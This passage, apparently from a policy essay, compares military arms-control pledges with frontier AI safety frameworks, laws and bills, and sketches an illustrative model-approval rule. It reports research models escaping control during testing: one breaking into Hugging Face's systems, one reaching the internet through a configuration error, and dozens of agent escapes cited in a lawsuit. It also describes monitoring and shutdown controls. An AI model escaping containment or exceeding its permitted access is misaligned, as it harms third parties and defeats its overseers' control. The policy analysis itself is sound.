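These two cases can't show which of the five points matters most. The anti-satellite pledge is more precise than the drone declaration, its breaches are easier to see, and it conflicts less with commercial interests. Any of these differences could explain why it has lasted longer. A precise rule whose breaches were easy to see, but which conflicted with commercial interests, would be more informative. The two cases also share an author and the same two main opponents, and the drone declaration is more than five years older, so it has had more time to fail.

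A simpler explanation for who joined is that countries promise not to do things they never planned to do. This fits both cases. When Australia made the anti-satellite pledge, Payload noted that the country had never demonstrated such a weapon. The United States had used one, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that it had stated no intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. Most of the drone declaration's signatories likewise had no armed drones to export. If this explanation is right, most signatories had nothing to give up, and the rules had little to do with their restraint. The same explanation would apply to a ministry that adopted senior review without owning any autonomous weapons.

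The explanation probably goes slightly too far. Japan has ship-based interceptors of the type the United States used against a satellite in 2008, so it may have given up a real option, though there is no sign that it intended to use it. Governments can also change their plans after making a pledge. Britain, France and Germany all made this one in 2022 and have since shown interest in anti-satellite weapons, according to *Space security governance* (Raju 2026). The Secure World Foundation reports that France and Germany are interested in lasers for non-destructive use, which the pledge allows. They may simply want to protect their own satellites from debris. But if one of them built an anti-satellite missile, its generals asked to test it on a real satellite, and the government refused, citing the pledge, that would be much better evidence than any of the signatures so far.

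## What this implies for governing frontier AI

Frontier AI companies have also written internal rules that governments later copied. There is no sign that the companies based these rules on Directive 3000.09. Anthropic, which published the first such policy in September 2023, loosely modelled its risk tiers on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The military cases suggest what could go wrong as the companies' rules spread, though they don't explain where those rules came from.

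### From one company's policy to state law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked safety measures to capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic would test its models for these abilities and prepare stronger safeguards before a model reached a threshold. If the safeguards were late, the policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

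Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) calls for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable" and describes its framework as an example for other companies.

The idea spread quickly. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended "responsible capability scaling", in which companies set thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if safeguards aren't in place. The name and content are so close to Anthropic's that Britain very probably borrowed them. In December OpenAI (2023) adopted its first Preparedness Framework, which limited the development or deployment of a model according to its risk level and set up a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with thresholds it called Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR,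 a research group that tests AI models, finds that the companies' policies share vocabulary and procedures, including conditions for halting development, testing timetables and oversight arrangements.

At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no one could penalise a company for exceeding them. Signing may have required little new from OpenAI. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the next summit, it began its section on frontier risk with the framework it had published five months before Seoul.

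The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 had more force, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The code also covers risks that some companies had neglected, such as harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company is still in the early stages of developing an approach to that risk.

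California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's.

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What happens before release | Who approves | When the company must stop |
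|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Tests for dangerous abilities | Anthropic's leadership | When safeguards aren't ready |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | A risk assessment | No named post | When it can't keep risks below its thresholds |
| EU code, 2025 | Each company, for risks that include four the code specifies | A report to the AI Office | No named post | When it finds the risks unacceptable |
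| California and New York laws, 2025 | Each company | A published summary of its assessments | No named post | Only when its own framework requires it |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation that requires companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers have mostly copied the duty to have a procedure and have been less willing to copy the original promise to stop.

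A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also seems to have borrowed from California's law. According to ArcaMax, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish "frontier AI frameworks". California's law uses the same term and the same revenue threshold, and two groups of drafters are unlikely to have picked that number independently. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and so would have suspended much of California's law.

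### When Anthropic rewrote its own policy

Anthropic had adjusted its policy several times before it changed the central promise. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing requirements that it had to meet itself.

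Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

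The argument depends on how rivals would respond. If they would continue at the same speed regardless, a pause by Anthropic would achieve little. But if a company stopped and explained why, regulators might act or its rivals' customers might become nervous, and then the promise would be worth keeping. Nobody has tested this, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Critics also felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a leading author of the new version, says that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic objected that the old text had read as an unconditional promise and that making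 it conditional was a massive change. The post is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, but the critic's complaint still stands, because a promise is weak if the company can withdraw it when competition gets harder, which is when the promise matters.

The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits Anthropic to delay if the company has a model that can largely automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

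As with the military rules, the copies stayed the same when the original changed. Anthropic is still a signatory to the Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. California's law requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but doesn't let the state reject the change.

Anthropic's conduct and its written commitments have since moved in opposite directions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its general promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the decision, also proposed principles for AI legislation. A company can evidently hold back without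 a rule that forces it to, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

### How companies approve models now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

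*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards for models in development. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff can use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round safety restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, staff run further tests and review the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

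The two gates resemble the Pentagon's two senior reviews, but they come at different points. The directive does not require review of research and prototypes until formal development begins. Waiting that long would be a mistake with frontier models, as an incident at OpenAI showed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, a research model got past its controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the model, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

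In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

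The decision-makers also differ. The Pentagon's three reviewers must all agree, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process, so the advisers cannot block a release by themselves.

Still, OpenAI's procedure seems to have changed what the company did. According to EconoTimes' summary of OpenAI's own account, it delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. No comparable example is public for the Pentagon's senior review. The evidence comes only from OpenAI, and a company might describe an ordinary delay as caution, but OpenAI did name the model. OpenAI's standards for evidence are less settled. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should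 be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases, like those for aircraft, an aspiration.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each one. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This is a good design because the argument that competition makes most tempting gets the most scrutiny. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on reviewing models before internal use.

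Outside checks are newer. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model qualifies, though the trust can also request a review. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

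The White House has asked for something similar. In September six companies signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic's limits on military use, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so at least one official now helps make both military and civilian policy on these companies.

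### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, pending in December 2026, that would give somebody outside the company a say. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
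| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act follows the companies' sequence most closely, with tests before internal use and again before release, but the Commerce Secretary could refuse approval. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. This is a marked change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

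Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest bill, would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. The delay is a problem because companies may be using quite different procedures by then. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

Staffing could matter as much as the wording of a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to make a model's release depend on a federal assessment, and warned that the requirement would bind labs only to the extent that the agency had the capacity to assess them. It added that, because there are roughly five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation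 that backs the bill, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers would do better if the government held them accountable for results. His argument depends on that accountability, because verifiers that compete for the labs' business have a reason to be lenient.

### Does the military lesson carry over?

The case for starting with internal procedures is stronger for frontier AI than it was for weapons. Within eight months, sixteen companies had promised to adopt a version of Anthropic's approach, and within about two years California had turned much of it into law. Companies could also correct the details as they learned. After readers pointed out an ambiguity in version 3.0's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic clarified it in about five weeks. A legislature would have taken far longer, and might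 not have known what to write without the companies' drafts.

Companies have learned from the laws in turn. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices meet California's and the EU's requirements. It said that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

The weaknesses have spread too. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must announce any such change publicly, which is more than the Pentagon's directive requires for a waiver, but the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Vague terms also leave room for conflicting judgments, as they do in the military texts. The standard in Anthropic's recommendations is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and in the EU code it is "acceptable"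 risk, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking its rules.

Verification is easier for AI models than for weapons, at least after release. Anyone can question a public model and compare its behaviour with the company's description, while few people outside a defence ministry will ever test its drones. US states can also go to court. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped their testing environments, and is seeking an order that would require safeguards. A model that only staff can use is much harder to check, and OpenAI says some of the most serious incidents involved models at that stage.

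Unlike the military rules, these procedures belong to companies. Governments settle for non-binding norms on weapons largely because no higher authority can bind them. A national government can pass laws for the companies on its territory, so it has less excuse to rely on voluntary promises, though it can't bind developers abroad. The companies' incentives also resemble those behind armed drone exports more than those behind the pledge on anti-satellite tests, because a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

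Another difference is that releasing a model may be irreversible. An army can withdraw a faulty missile from service. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Stolen weights create the same problem. Monitoring after release can therefore make up for mistakenly approving a model the company hosts, but it does little once others have the weights.

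### A worked example of an approval rule

Suppose a company wanted an equivalent of senior review for models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that kind of threshold. The rule might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

1. **Trigger.** The company needs approval before staff use the model outside research, and again before release, if the model without its safeguards breaks into a well-defended practice network in at least one of 20 attempts. An update needs new approval if it succeeds twice as often as the approved version.
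2. **Approvers.** The chief executive, the head of safety and a board member from outside the company's management must all agree in writing. A regulator can block the release.
3. **Evidence.** The approvers see test results with and without safeguards, and an outside assessor's report. Before release they also see every serious alert from 30 days of staff use. Outside testers must have spent 200 hours without finding a reliable way round the safeguards.
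4. **Waiver.** The three approvers may give named security teams access for 30 days to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A rival's release is not a reason for a waiver, and no waiver can cover a general release or the publication of weights.
5. **Notice.** The regulator hears of a planned release 30 days ahead and of a waiver within 72 hours. On release day the company publishes a summary, including any outside assessor's objections. Every year it publishes how many requests it approved, refused and saw withdrawn.

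In a hypothetical case, a new model succeeds in six of 20 attempts, and the three approvers allow staff to use it. A month later they meet to discuss release, but the outside testers have found a way round the safeguards after 50 hours, and the head of safety refuses. The chief executive wants to go ahead because a competitor has just released a similar model. The waiver doesn't allow it, so engineers spend three weeks fixing the fault and the testers start again. When all three agree, the company notifies the regulator and waits another 30 days.

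If the rule were only company policy, the board could rewrite it the same evening and release the model the next day. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows a new version to take effect the day it is published. A sixth clause could delay any loosening of the rule for 90 days, so that fixing the fault would be quicker than changing the rule. The board might delete that clause too, but California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own published framework, so a delay written into that framework would have some legal force. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a leading AI company and probably would not be enough of a deterrent by itself.

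| Feature | Does it help the rule spread? | Does it make the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Three named approvers | Yes, because most companies already have these posts | Only a little, because the company chooses all three |
| A measured trigger | Less so, because companies use different tests | Yes, because an outsider can repeat the test |
| The regulator's power to block | No, because it needs a law and expert staff | Yes, more than any other feature |
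| A waiver that excludes competition | No, because companies with strong rivals will resist it | Yes, because it removes the most tempting excuse |
| Fixed dates for notice | Yes, because they cost little | Partly, because outsiders can see a missed date |
| A delay before loosening | Perhaps, if rivals accept the same delay | Yes, if a law holds the company to it |

The approvers and the notice dates would probably spread first, as similar features of the existing frameworks have. A legislature would do better to start with the dates, because a court can establish a breach of a notice deadline without deciding how dangerous the model was. The power to block would take longer to spread and would be hardest to use on foreign models. A government could forbid local companies to offer a foreign model, but it could not stop the developer from publishing the weights.
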